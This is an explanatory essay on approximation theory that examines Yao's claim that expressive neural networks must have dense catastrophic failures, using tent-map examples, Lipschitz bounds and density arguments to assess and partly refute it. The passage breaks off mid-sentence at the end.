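# Expressive power and controllability in neural networks: must one be traded for the other?

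## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial neural networks are the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. A network design's expressive power is the range of functions it can represent. Controllability, in the sense that matters for safety, is the ability to guarantee that a network's behaviour stays within stated limits. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that the two are incompatible. It claims that catastrophic failure points become denser among a network's inputs as its expressive power grows, and that nobody can dependably control a network expressive enough to be useful. The argument uses a few ideas from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple formulas can approximate complicated functions.

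### Networks as function approximators

A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. For example, a function can take a photograph, given as a list of perhaps a million pixel values, and return the probability that it shows a cat, but the rule is too complicated for anyone to write down. A function approximator is a formula with adjustable numbers, flexible enough that some setting of those numbers brings it close to the desired function. The straight line $y = ax + b$ is a function approximator with two adjustable numbers, but it approximates curves poorly. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) note at the start of their survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, that neural networks are now the dominant function approximators in machine learning.

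A network gets its flexibility by alternating two operations. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max\{0, z\}$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the activation function, stacking layers would add no flexibility, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

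A network with one input, two hidden units and one output unit is enough to show the mechanism:

$$\tau(x) = \sigma\big(2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

| Input $x$ | First hidden unit, $\sigma(x)$ | Second hidden unit, $\sigma(x-\tfrac12)$ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
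| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |

The graph is shaped like a tent. It is flat at zero, rises with slope 2 to a peak at ½, falls with slope −2 to zero at 1, and is flat again after that. The four straight pieces are the network's linear regions. They meet at three kinks, where the slope changes abruptly but the output does not jump. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. With many inputs, the kinks form sheets that divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear on each region.

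The number of kinks grows quickly with depth. If the output of the tent network feeds into a second copy of itself, the new graph has two peaks; a third copy makes four, and ten copies (thirty units in all) make 512. Telgarsky used this doubling in 2016 to prove that some functions a deep network can compute with few units require exponentially many in a shallow one. Mukherjee and Talukdar present this result as a leading example of how depth adds to expressive power.

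The standard measure of a function's steepness is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For $f(x) = 3x$ the constant is 3, so moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.03. The single tent has constant 2. Ten tents in a row have constant 1,024, and moving the input by 0.001 can change the output from 0 to 1. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore a modest guarantee, because it limits how much a small change to the input can change the output.

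### The universal approximation theorem

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), Cybenko proved that networks with a single hidden layer and an S-shaped activation function can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White reached much the same result by a different proof in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989). *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) showed that every continuous activation function works except polynomials, so ReLU does too. A polynomial activation fails because the sum of the units is still a polynomial of the same limited degree, however many units one adds.

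By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network $F$ with one hidden layer that satisfies $|F(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of $K$. A family of networks with this property is called a universal approximator. The property belongs to the whole family, which has no limit on the number of units. A single network with fixed weights is one function, so it approximates only functions close to it.

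Mukherjee and Talukdar give an elementary version with a short proof. They take a function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant $C$, and use units that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They divide the interval into $m$ equal pieces and choose the weights so that, at the start of each piece, the network's output steps to the value of $f$ there. Within a piece, $f$ can change by at most $C/m$, so $C/\varepsilon$ units (rounded up) keep the error within $\varepsilon$. With 200 units, the error for the tent function is at most 0.01. The number of units grows steeply with the number of inputs. A comparable construction for ReLU networks with $d$ inputs divides the cube into cells of side $\delta$ and needs on the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ units, or about ten billion for ten inputs and cells of side 0.1.

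The theorem does not constrain what a network does outside the region $K$, and Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not settle how many units a given accuracy requires. More importantly, the theorem shows only that good weights exist. Training adjusts a network's weights, usually in many small steps, to reduce its error on a set of examples, and nothing in the theorem implies that this process finds the good weights. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning", and Hornik and colleagues list inadequate learning first among the reasons a network might fail in practice.

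The existence of good weights does not guarantee that some procedure will find them. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) constructed classification problems in which a network that nearly minimises the training error provably exists, yet no algorithm that reads the data to finite precision, even a randomised one, can compute it with probability better than one half. These problems were specially built, and ordinary training often works well.

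Training also checks the network only at the examples, whereas the theorem concerns every point of the region. This matters most for overparameterised networks, which have many more parameters than training examples. Hornik and colleagues showed that $n$ hidden units of a suitable kind are enough to reproduce any $n$ data points exactly. A network with more than $n$ such units can therefore fit its whole training set of $n$ examples, including any mislabelled ones, which is known as interpolation. It can usually do so in many ways that differ away from the examples, so a perfect score on the training data does not by itself determine how the network behaves between them.

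### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a network err. Typically, the input is an image, and a change too faint for a human to notice makes the classifier switch to a wrong label. Bastounis and colleagues say the problem occurs in virtually every application of trained classifiers and remains unsolved despite a vast literature. They also report that Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers found single perturbations that each fool a network on many inputs.

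Even the small tent network can have an adversarial example. Suppose an output of at least 0.5 counts as "yes", and "yes" is the correct answer for every input between 0.2 and 0.8. At $x = 0.251$ the output is 0.502, which gives the correct answer, but at $x = 0.249$ it is 0.498, which gives the wrong one. The outputs differ by only 0.004, and the nearest kinks are far away, at 0 and ½. The error occurs because the decision boundary is at 0.25 instead of 0.2.

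### What Yao claims

Jasper Yao is the sole author of the 2025 paper and lists no affiliation beyond an e-mail address at aivillage.org. Yao posted the 17-page paper to the preprint server arXiv on 3 July 2025, in the machine learning category, and the arXiv record lists no journal. A month earlier, Yao had argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds in *The Alignment Trap* (2025). Searches of the web and of preprint servers found reposted copies of the July abstract but no published reply supporting or rebutting the paper.

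Yao argues that in every universal approximator, the expressive power needed for useful computation is "inextricably linked to a dense set of instabilities", which make perfect, reliable control mathematically impossible. Yao uses "catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an input near which a tiny change drastically changes behaviour. Yao gives three arguments, intended to cover every architecture.

The first concerns networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which Yao says make up over 90 per cent of modern universal approximators. Each unit adds a boundary where the slope changes, and Yao treats these boundaries as the places where catastrophes occur. A more expressive network has more of them, so a randomly chosen input is less likely to be a safe distance from them all. Yao concludes that the density of catastrophic points is directly proportional to expressive power, and gives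 formulas and sample calculations for the claim.

For networks with smooth activation functions, which have no kinks, Yao uses singularity theory, the study of points where a smooth function degenerates. The curve $y = x^2$ has such a point at zero, where it stops falling and starts to rise. Yao cites a theorem of Hassler Whitney for the premise that almost every smooth function has a dense set of these singularities, meaning that every ball in the input space, however small, contains one. Since sufficiently large networks can closely approximate any smooth function, Yao concludes that almost all sufficiently complex networks must have dense catastrophes as well.

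Yao's third argument contains three different lines of reasoning, and a defence of one would not automatically support the others. In the abstract, Yao observes that adversarial examples appear across architectures, training procedures and problem domains, and infers that the cause lies in the tasks themselves. On this view, the functions that solve real problems are full of abrupt changes, which a successful model has to reproduce. In the body of the paper, Yao relies more on the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Yao writes that in trained networks the most sensitive direction typically exceeds the least sensitive by a factor of a million to a hundred million, and that this imbalance forces instability. In the conclusion, Yao appeals instead to "generalization gaps", which arise because a network learns from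 finitely many examples.

Yao combines these arguments into what the paper calls an "Impossibility Sandwich". Let $C$ be a network's complexity, measured by its number of units or parameters. A useful network must have at least some complexity $C_{\min}$, because a task such as modelling English involves a great deal of information about how outputs depend on inputs, and the network needs enough parameters to hold it. A safe network can have complexity of at most $C_0$, because beyond that more than a tolerable share of inputs lies near a catastrophe. Yao concludes that $C_{\min} \gg C_0$, so any network complex enough to be useful is far too complex to be safe.

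Yao answers the objection that neural networks plainly work by arguing that a network can be useful and uncontrollable at the same time, because its failures are mostly latent. People test networks on data from a small part of the input space, so ordinary inputs seldom trigger catastrophic failures, while adversarial or unfamiliar ones trigger them easily. Many tasks also tolerate occasional errors. Training favours settings that make a network stable on the training data, but it doesn't guarantee stability on other inputs. Yao calls the problem that remains "residual uncontrollability" and argues that no training, safety or alignment technique can remove it.

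### Why the answer matters

Other impossibility arguments about AI safety use the theory of computation. Rice's theorem of 1953 establishes that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses this and related results to prove that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable all at once. This result limits how well safety can be checked, but safe systems could still exist, and particular systems could even be proved safe if engineers designed them with checking in mind. Yao's claim is about the networks themselves, and if it holds, no capable network is free of dense catastrophes.

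No training method could then produce a capable network with guarantees of this kind, whatever the data, optimiser or architecture. Yao applies the same conclusion to AI systems used as safety tools, arguing that anything able to check a universal approximator would have to be one itself and would have the same failures. Yao's list of methods that would fail includes automated safety verification, interpretability research (the attempt to understand a network's internal workings) and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge find the truth. Developers and regulators would have to restrict capability severely, accept dense failures and rely on monitoring, or abandon such guarantees and adopt a new conception of safety.

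A flaw in the proofs would not make networks controllable. We would still have to answer narrower questions: which limits we want to guarantee, on which inputs, and whether a particular architecture and training method can guarantee them.

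## Exact meanings of expressive power, failure point and density

Yao's claim connects expressive power, catastrophe and density. Each term has several definitions, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. The trade-off is trivially true under one definition of expressive power, while a short argument refutes it under others.

### Measures of expressive power

Universality cannot rank two families of networks that both have it. It is also a property of a family of networks, not of a single network, but Yao states the paper's main quantitative theorem for "any universal approximator" $f$ of complexity $C$, as if one function with a fixed number of units could be universal. To compare large networks with small ones, we need a quantity that varies with size.

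One such quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" above some threshold on a line and "no" below it can give a single point either label. But with two points, no threshold produces "yes" on the left and "no" on the right, so the VC dimension is 1. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers lies between $a\,WL\log(W/L)$ and $b\,WL\log W$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Depth matters because a network can store a table of yes-or-no answers in the binary digits of its weights and use its layers to read them. The first layer selects a number, and later layers strip off its digits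 until they reach the right one. A network with on the order of $m+n$ weights can therefore hold any table of $mn$ answers.

Another measure, for piecewise-linear networks, is the number of linear regions. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network with $m$ inputs and $n$ hidden layers of $k$ units has at most on the order of $k^{mn}$ regions. With two inputs and four units per layer, the first layer defines four lines, which cut the plane into at most 11 pieces. Each later layer can cut every existing piece into at most 11, so three layers give at most 1,331. This bound holds for any weights, and typical networks can have far fewer regions.

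Raghu and colleagues also proposed a measure that they call trajectory length. They move the input along a path $x(t)$ and compute the length of the path that the output traces:

$$\ell = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)) \right\| dt$$

For a network with one output, this is the total distance the output travels up and down. As the input of the ten-tent network moves from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 a total of 512 times, so it travels 1,024.

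Universality and VC dimension describe a whole class of functions. Region counts, trajectory length and the Lipschitz constant can also describe one trained function, and there they can diverge widely:

| Function on the interval from 0 to 1 | Linear regions | Distance the output travels | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tents in a row | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The same network with its output divided by 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
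| The straight line $y = 1{,}024x$ | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The first two functions come from the same architecture and have exactly the same kinks, but the output of the second never changes by more than its input does. Setting the final weights to zero would turn the network into a constant function without changing the VC dimension of its architecture. We therefore can't infer much about how a particular function behaves from the expressive power of its class.

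Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, define expressiveness as the Lipschitz constant, which makes a more expressive function less stable by definition. They were interested in this constant because a small value guarantees the stability of some control systems. In one simulation they put random networks of 300 units into a feedback loop. With all the units in one layer, every sampled network met the stability test. With the units spread over 30 layers of ten, only 32 per cent did. All of these networks had weights of the same typical size, and Zhou and Schoellig suggest keeping the weights small as one way to ensure stability. Their definition is a poor guide to usefulness, though, because it gives the line $y = 1{,}024x$ the same expressiveness as the ten tents, although the line can only multiply.

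### Random networks and the effect of training

Many results on the benefits of depth use hand-built weights, like those of the ten tents. Raghu and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2016, objected that nobody had evidence of trained networks resembling such constructions. They studied networks with random weights instead, which is how training normally begins. For ReLU layers of width $k$ whose weights have variance $\sigma^2/k$, they reported that the expected length of a curve after $d$ layers is at least of the order of

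$$\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+1}}\right)^{d}$$

times its original length. With the usual choice of $\sigma^2 = 2$ and wide layers, the bracket is about 1.41, and thirty layers would stretch the curve more than 30,000-fold. If ordinary networks really started out this way, great depth would bring great sensitivity with it.

The published formula lacks a factor of 2 in the denominator. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found the slip and confirmed it with the original authors. With the 2 restored, the bracket is about 0.71, and the bound no longer implies any growth. Hanin and colleagues then proved that the expected ratio of output length to input length is approximately

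$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac58\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\Big),$$

where $c$ is close to 1 and the $n_\ell$ are the widths of the hidden layers. For five inputs, five outputs and 20 hidden layers of 20 units, this gives about 0.5, so the curve comes out roughly half as long as it went in. Exponential growth requires larger weights. Doubling every weight doubles the stretch at each layer, which multiplies the length by about two million in this example.

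These results describe untrained networks and may not hold after training. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) reported in *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* that training shortened the curves when the initial weights were large ($\sigma^2 = 16$) and lengthened them when the weights were smaller ($\sigma^2 = 3$). They concluded that training trades off expressiveness against stability. In the longer paper, an image classifier initialized at $\sigma^2 = 2$ showed no exponential growth at first, in line with the later correction, but developed it during training.

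Fitting the data pushed these networks towards steeper functions, which is evidence of a real tension but weaker evidence that they had to become steep. When Raghu and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, the curves became shorter and accuracy improved. A penalty on curve length worked about as well. At least on that task, much of the extra length contributed nothing to accuracy.

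### The padding argument

A larger architecture can usually compute everything that a smaller one of the same kind can. If we add a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero to a small network that meets some safety standard, nothing the new unit computes reaches the output, so the enlarged network gives the same answer as the original on every input. The same is true if we add a million such units. The larger architecture can compute far more functions, but this particular network has exactly the same failures as before.

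The statement "every more expressive network fails more densely" is therefore false. In symbols, if $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of functions that networks with $n$ units can compute, and $\rho(f)$ is the failure density of $f$, then $\mathcal{F}_n \subseteq \mathcal{F}_{n+1}$ and

$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{n+1}} \rho(f) \;\le\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} \rho(f).$$

Adding units to an architecture never raises the lowest failure density it permits. This is still true if we consider only the networks that reach a given accuracy.

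Yao's complexity $C$ counts idle units along with working ones, so this argument applies directly to the paper's bound. Under the bound, the safe share of inputs is at most $K\exp(-\alpha C/\delta^d)$, where $K$ is normally 1. For the tent network with a million idle units and $\delta = 0.01$, that limit is practically zero. But moving the input by less than 0.01 changes the tent's output by less than 0.02, with or without the idle units, so the tent has no sensitive points if $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 or more.

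Engineers use padding to save computation. *Net2Net* (2015) describes how to start a larger network so that it computes exactly the same function as a smaller one, and then continue training it. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) extends the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It gives six ways to enlarge a transformer, including wider layers, more layers and more attention heads, and proves that none of them changes the output on any input. Each method sets certain new weights to zero, and two also rescale existing numbers. These steps are needed because, as *Exact Network Surgery* (2026) points out, simpler copying methods that are exact for plain ReLU networks stop being exact when there are normalisation layers.

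Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, tested exact copying on a transformer that grew from 253 million to 857 million parameters. At the moment of growth, the largest difference between the two models' outputs on a test batch was 0.00. Lok also found that, at that moment, small adjustments to the roughly 604 million new parameters could change the output in 36 new independent ways, one for each added block. Parameter count can therefore greatly overstate usable capacity.

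Yao could reply that a padded network does not use its power, and that the claim was about networks that do. This is reasonable, but it changes "every network" to "every trained network" or "every typical network", and counting units cannot establish either claim. Padding also does not guarantee how a network will behave after later training. When Lok trained the grown model on new kinds of text, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the old text rose from 28 to 481. A defender of the trade-off has to show that training reliably leads large networks to worse functions than small ones, even though the large networks can still compute the better functions.

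### What counts as a failure

Yao uses the term "$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-catastrophic" without defining it, applies it to the kinks of ReLU networks and to adversarial examples, and concludes from both that networks will behave dangerously. This treats a harmful output, a sensitive point, a kink and a misclassification as the same thing, but any one of them can occur without the others.

Suppose the tent network reads a sensor and sets the dose of a drug pump, and any dose above 0.9 is harmful. The same output also determines the yes-or-no label used earlier, with a cut-off of 0.5. The correct label is "yes" for readings between 0.2 and 0.8. A reading is sensitive if changing it by less than 0.01 can change the output by more than 0.1.

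| Network and input | Output | Harmful | Sensitive | Kink | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tent, $x = 0.47$ | 0.94 | yes | no | no | no |
| Ten tents, $x = 0.3$ | 0.8 | no | yes | no | no |
| One tent, $x = 0$ | 0 | no | no | yes | no |
| One tent, $x = 0.22$ | 0.44 | no | no | no | yes |

A network that always delivers a lethal dose has no kinks and a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet every input is a failure point. A thermostat that switches the heating off sharply at 20 degrees is very sensitive there, but it works as intended. A language model can answer a question about poisons accurately and still cause harm. Anyone who infers danger from kinks or sensitivity therefore has to show that the outputs near those points fall in the harmful set.

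### What "dense" can mean

The rational numbers are dense among the real numbers in the topological sense, since every interval, however short, contains some of them. They also have total length zero. We can list them and cover the first with an interval of length $\eta/2$, the second with one of length $\eta/4$, and so on, so that the intervals have a total length of at most $\eta$, which can be as small as we like. If the failure points were the rationals, a number drawn uniformly from an interval would fail with probability zero, yet every number would have failures arbitrarily close to it.

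A fat Cantor set has the opposite properties. From the interval between 0 and 1, remove the middle piece of length 1/4. From each of the two remaining pieces remove the middle 1/16, from each of the next four remove the middle 1/64, and continue forever. The total length removed is

$$\frac14 + \frac{2}{16} + \frac{4}{64} + \dots = \frac12,$$

so the points that remain have total length 1/2. They contain no interval, because every piece eventually loses its middle. If these points were the failures, half of all inputs would fail, but every interval, however short, would contain a shorter one with no failures in it. A set can thus be dense and negligible in volume, or large in volume and nowhere dense.

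These sets compare differently again if failure density means the share of inputs that fail or lie within $\delta$ of a failure. When the failing inputs are the rationals, the share that fail is 0, but the share within $\delta$ of a failure is 1 for every positive $\delta$. Anyone who reports a single figure for density therefore has to say which share it is.

Both shares also depend on the distribution of inputs. Almost all possible images look like television static, and a classifier's behaviour on them matters little to someone who will show it only photographs. How close the failures come to real data matters more to that person. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, suggest that adversarial examples arise where a decision boundary runs close to the thin region that real images occupy. Even a flat boundary can produce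 them. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 1 from an image with a million pixel values. A step of length 1 straight towards the boundary reaches it, but a random step of length 100 typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from it, so random noise would almost never reveal the problem. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) proposes measuring the relative volume of harmful changes around an input, as well as checking whether one exists.

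Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", which would explain why attackers find examples that tests miss. Tanay and Griffin built a classifier with this property. It is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it answers correctly for irrational numbers and wrongly for rational ones. It is therefore right on a random number with probability 1, but has errors arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin then asked why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

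Yao's paper needs something similar. Yao concludes in one corollary that nearly any input to a large enough network could be a failure, but later concedes that "a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe". Both could be true if the failures were dense but had measure zero, like the rationals, or if most inputs merely lay within some fixed distance of a failure.

### Why a continuous network cannot fail densely

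A continuous network cannot have failures like the rationals if it gives even one clearly safe answer. Let $f$ be the network, $B$ the set of harmful outputs and $x_0$ an input. Suppose that $f(x_0)$ lies outside the closure of $B$, which consists of $B$ together with every point that $B$ approaches arbitrarily closely. Then the distance $s$ from $f(x_0)$ to $B$ is greater than zero. By continuity, there is a radius $r > 0$ such that

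$$\|x - x_0\| < r \quad\text{implies}\quad \|f(x) - f(x_0)\| < s.$$

Every point of $B$ is at least $s$ away from $f(x_0)$, so none of these outputs can be in $B$. The whole ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$ is free of failure points. If $f$ also has a Lipschitz constant $L > 0$, then $\|f(x)-f(x_0)\| \le L\|x-x_0\|$, and the radius is at least

$$r = \frac{s}{L}.$$

Suppose a drug pump's network has Lipschitz constant 5, doses of 0.9 or more are harmful, and a reading of 0.3 produces a dose of 0.7. The distance to the harmful set is 0.2, so the radius is at least $0.2/5 = 0.04$. Every reading strictly between 0.26 and 0.34 is safe, regardless of how many units the network has or what else it does.

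A dense failure set would have a point in that ball, which is a contradiction. Failures can be literally dense in a continuous network only if every output is harmful or on the edge of being harmful. No useful system is like that, so the literal version of Yao's claim is false for continuous networks of any size.

One way to save the claim that failures are dense is to choose an odd harmful set that contains every output except the exactly correct number. The closure of that set is the whole output space, so the theorem does not apply. Failures would then be dense in almost any approximator, but only because an error in the tenth decimal place would count as one. With any positive tolerance around the correct output, the theorem applies again.

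The result is about failure points, and sensitive points can behave differently. In the ten-tent network, every input between 0 and 1 is sensitive by the standard in the table above. This depends on the numbers chosen, since a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ has no sensitive points when $L\delta \le \varepsilon$. Failures can also be common without being dense. A continuous function can have the fat Cantor set as its failure set and so fail on half of all inputs. Yao's claim can therefore survive only as a quantitative statement about what share of a specified set of inputs lies within a given distance of a failure.

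### Where the guarantee stops helping

Many systems make discontinuous decisions. A classifier computes continuous scores but reports only the winning label, which jumps at the decision boundary. The theorem still applies to the scores. If a score of 0.7 has to drop to 0.5 before the label changes, and the Lipschitz constant is 5, the label is constant within a radius of 0.04. If the label is wrong inside that ball, it is because the correct answer changes there, as it does for the tent network between 0.2 and 0.25. Some networks use units that jump, but a piecewise-linear network with finitely many such units jumps only along finitely many boundaries and is continuous everywhere else. Tanay and Griffin's number classifier has to switch its answer infinitely often in every interval, which no such network can do.

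Density is harder to apply to text, which has no arbitrarily small changes. If distance is the number of words or word fragments (tokens) that differ, the nearest other prompt is at distance 1, and a ball of radius ½ contains only the prompt itself. A dense failure set would have to include every possible prompt, so the theorem is true but not useful with this distance. Researchers often measure distance between embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest root-mean-square difference at any position in the text. This allows small distances, but a small ball around a prompt may contain no other text, and a harmful rewording may lie far outside it. For language models, the share of prompts within a few edits that fail is a more informative measure.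 A prompt of 128 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257 has about 6.4 million neighbours that differ in a single token, and continuity has no bearing on how many of them are dangerous.

Even where the theorem applies, the radius may be too small to be useful. If a system feeds its output back in as its next input ten times, a constant of 5 per step can compound to nearly ten million, and the guaranteed radius for a distance of 0.2 is then only about 0.00000002. The constants of a deep network's layers can compound in a similar way. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and these bounds multiply to about 800,000 with the normalisation layers left out.

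Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters and a limit on the Lipschitz constant. With a limit of 10, accuracy at predicting the next token of internet text was 21.2 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained baseline. They had to raise the limit to $10^{264}$ to match the baseline. At that limit, a distance of 0.2 would guarantee a radius of $2 \times 10^{-265}$, which is far below the rounding error of any ordinary computer.

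This is the most direct evidence so far of a conflict between performance and a provable guarantee, although the size of the conflict is uncertain. $10^{264}$ is an upper bound that combines the worst cases of each layer, and the true constant may be vastly smaller. Newhouse and colleagues suspect it is, because the largest internal signal they observed in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. A huge upper bound shows only that this method of proof has failed to rule out nearby failures. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45 per cent, one with a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8 and the other with a bound of 15.2. The classifier with the lower bound withstood larger adversarial changes, and its guaranteed radius is about 500 times larger for the same distance to the harmful set.

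## The argument from kinks in ReLU networks

Yao first argues that a ReLU network has more linear regions as it grows, that catastrophes occur at the boundaries between these regions, and that nearly every input to a large network is therefore close to a catastrophe. Large ReLU networks do normally have a great many of these boundaries, or kinks, though far fewer than Yao supposes, and a typical input is close to one. But a kink need not be a catastrophe, and the network's output need not even change steeply there.

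### How many linear regions a network has

Each tent added to a chain doubles the number of peaks. The tent maps each half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval, much as folding a strip of paper lays one half over the other, so whatever pattern later units produce over the whole interval appears twice, once in each half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a deep network can repeat this operation layer after layer because a tent's output also lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore a valid input to another tent.

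Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the folding to any number of inputs. Take a ReLU network with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, where $n$ is a multiple of $d$. They proved that, with suitable weights, it has at least

$$P\,\Big(\frac{n}{d}\Big)^{d(L-1)}$$

linear regions. The power counts the copies that the folds create, and $P$ is the number of pieces into which the last layer can cut each copy, which is 529 for 32 units and two inputs. If $n$ is at least twice $d$, the total grows exponentially with the number of layers.

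This result is about specially chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues showed that a small enough change to those weights destroys none of the regions, so random weights have some chance of producing as many, though they noted that this chance may be very small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network built from repeated tents, and the number of linear pieces fell sharply.

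Hanin and Rolnick also proved that, with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, regardless of how many layers they form. A unit creates a kink wherever its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To create many kinks, the sum must cross the threshold many times, which requires very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights of the usual size provide neither, so each unit typically adds about one kink along a line. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. The number of regions along a line dipped early in training and then recovered, but it always stayed within a small factor of the number of units.

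Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the count to the whole input space. For a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, where $N$ is at least $d$, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most $(TN)^d/d!$. The constant $T$ depends on how steep the units are and how widely their thresholds spread. Over the whole input space, they expect an average of about $N^d/d!$. The gap between possible and typical counts is already large for a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units:

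| Choice of weights | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for any weights | about 148 million |
| Folding construction | at least 34.7 million |
| Random weights, on average | about 4,600 |
| All weights zero | 1 |

A single layer of 96 units would typically give 4,657 regions, so arranging the same units in three layers makes almost no difference on average. The theorem does not guarantee that $T$ stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions. They trained the three-layer network to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane, a task for which many regions are useful. The number rose only by a small factor, and with too many points the network failed to learn at all.

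Training can change the number of linear regions while the architecture stays the same. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained one small image encoder with several different objectives and counted regions on a flat slice through three images. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and an accuracy of 88.0 per cent. A version trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5 per cent. These two versions differ in accuracy as well as in regions, but on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the most accurate version had fewer regions than the ordinary classifier. It scored 82.0 per cent with 41,413 regions, while the ordinary classifier scored 80.1 per cent with 78,178.

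Given these results, Yao can still use a weaker premise. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest kink and found that the average was between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ for a network with $N$ units. If this pattern holds for much larger networks than the ones they tested, a typical input to a network with a million units is at a distance of about $10^{-6}$ from the nearest kink.

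### What happens at a kink

The output does not jump at a kink, so the effect of a small change in the input there depends on how steep the function is on either side. Telgarsky (2015) noted in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* that a chain of $k$ tents has a Lipschitz constant of exactly $2^k$, so adding tents increases both the number of kinks and the steepness. But dividing the output of a chain of ten tents by 1,024 reduces every slope to 1 or −1 while keeping every kink.

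Yao could object, correctly, that this rescaling makes no real difference to a classifier. If we lower the cut-off for "yes" from ½ to 1/2,048, the rescaled network gives the same labels as the original, and they still flip 1,024 times as the input goes from 0 to 1. For a classifier, the slope matters only relative to the distance between the score and the cut-off, and rescaling changes both by the same factor.

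A different function with the same kinks meets the objection. Let $T(x)$ be the output of the ten tents, and define

$$g(x) = x + \frac{T(x)}{2{,}048}.$$

A ReLU network can compute $g$ by using a few extra units to carry $x$ forward unchanged. The slope of $g$ alternates between 1.5 and 0.5, so the function still has 1,024 pieces. But it always increases, going from 0 to 1 and crossing ½ only at $x = ½$. With a cut-off of ½, $g$ therefore gives the same label as the straight line $y = x$ everywhere in the interval, even though every input is within 0.0005 of a kink.

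Steepness without many kinks is just as easy to arrange. Two units are enough to build a ramp:

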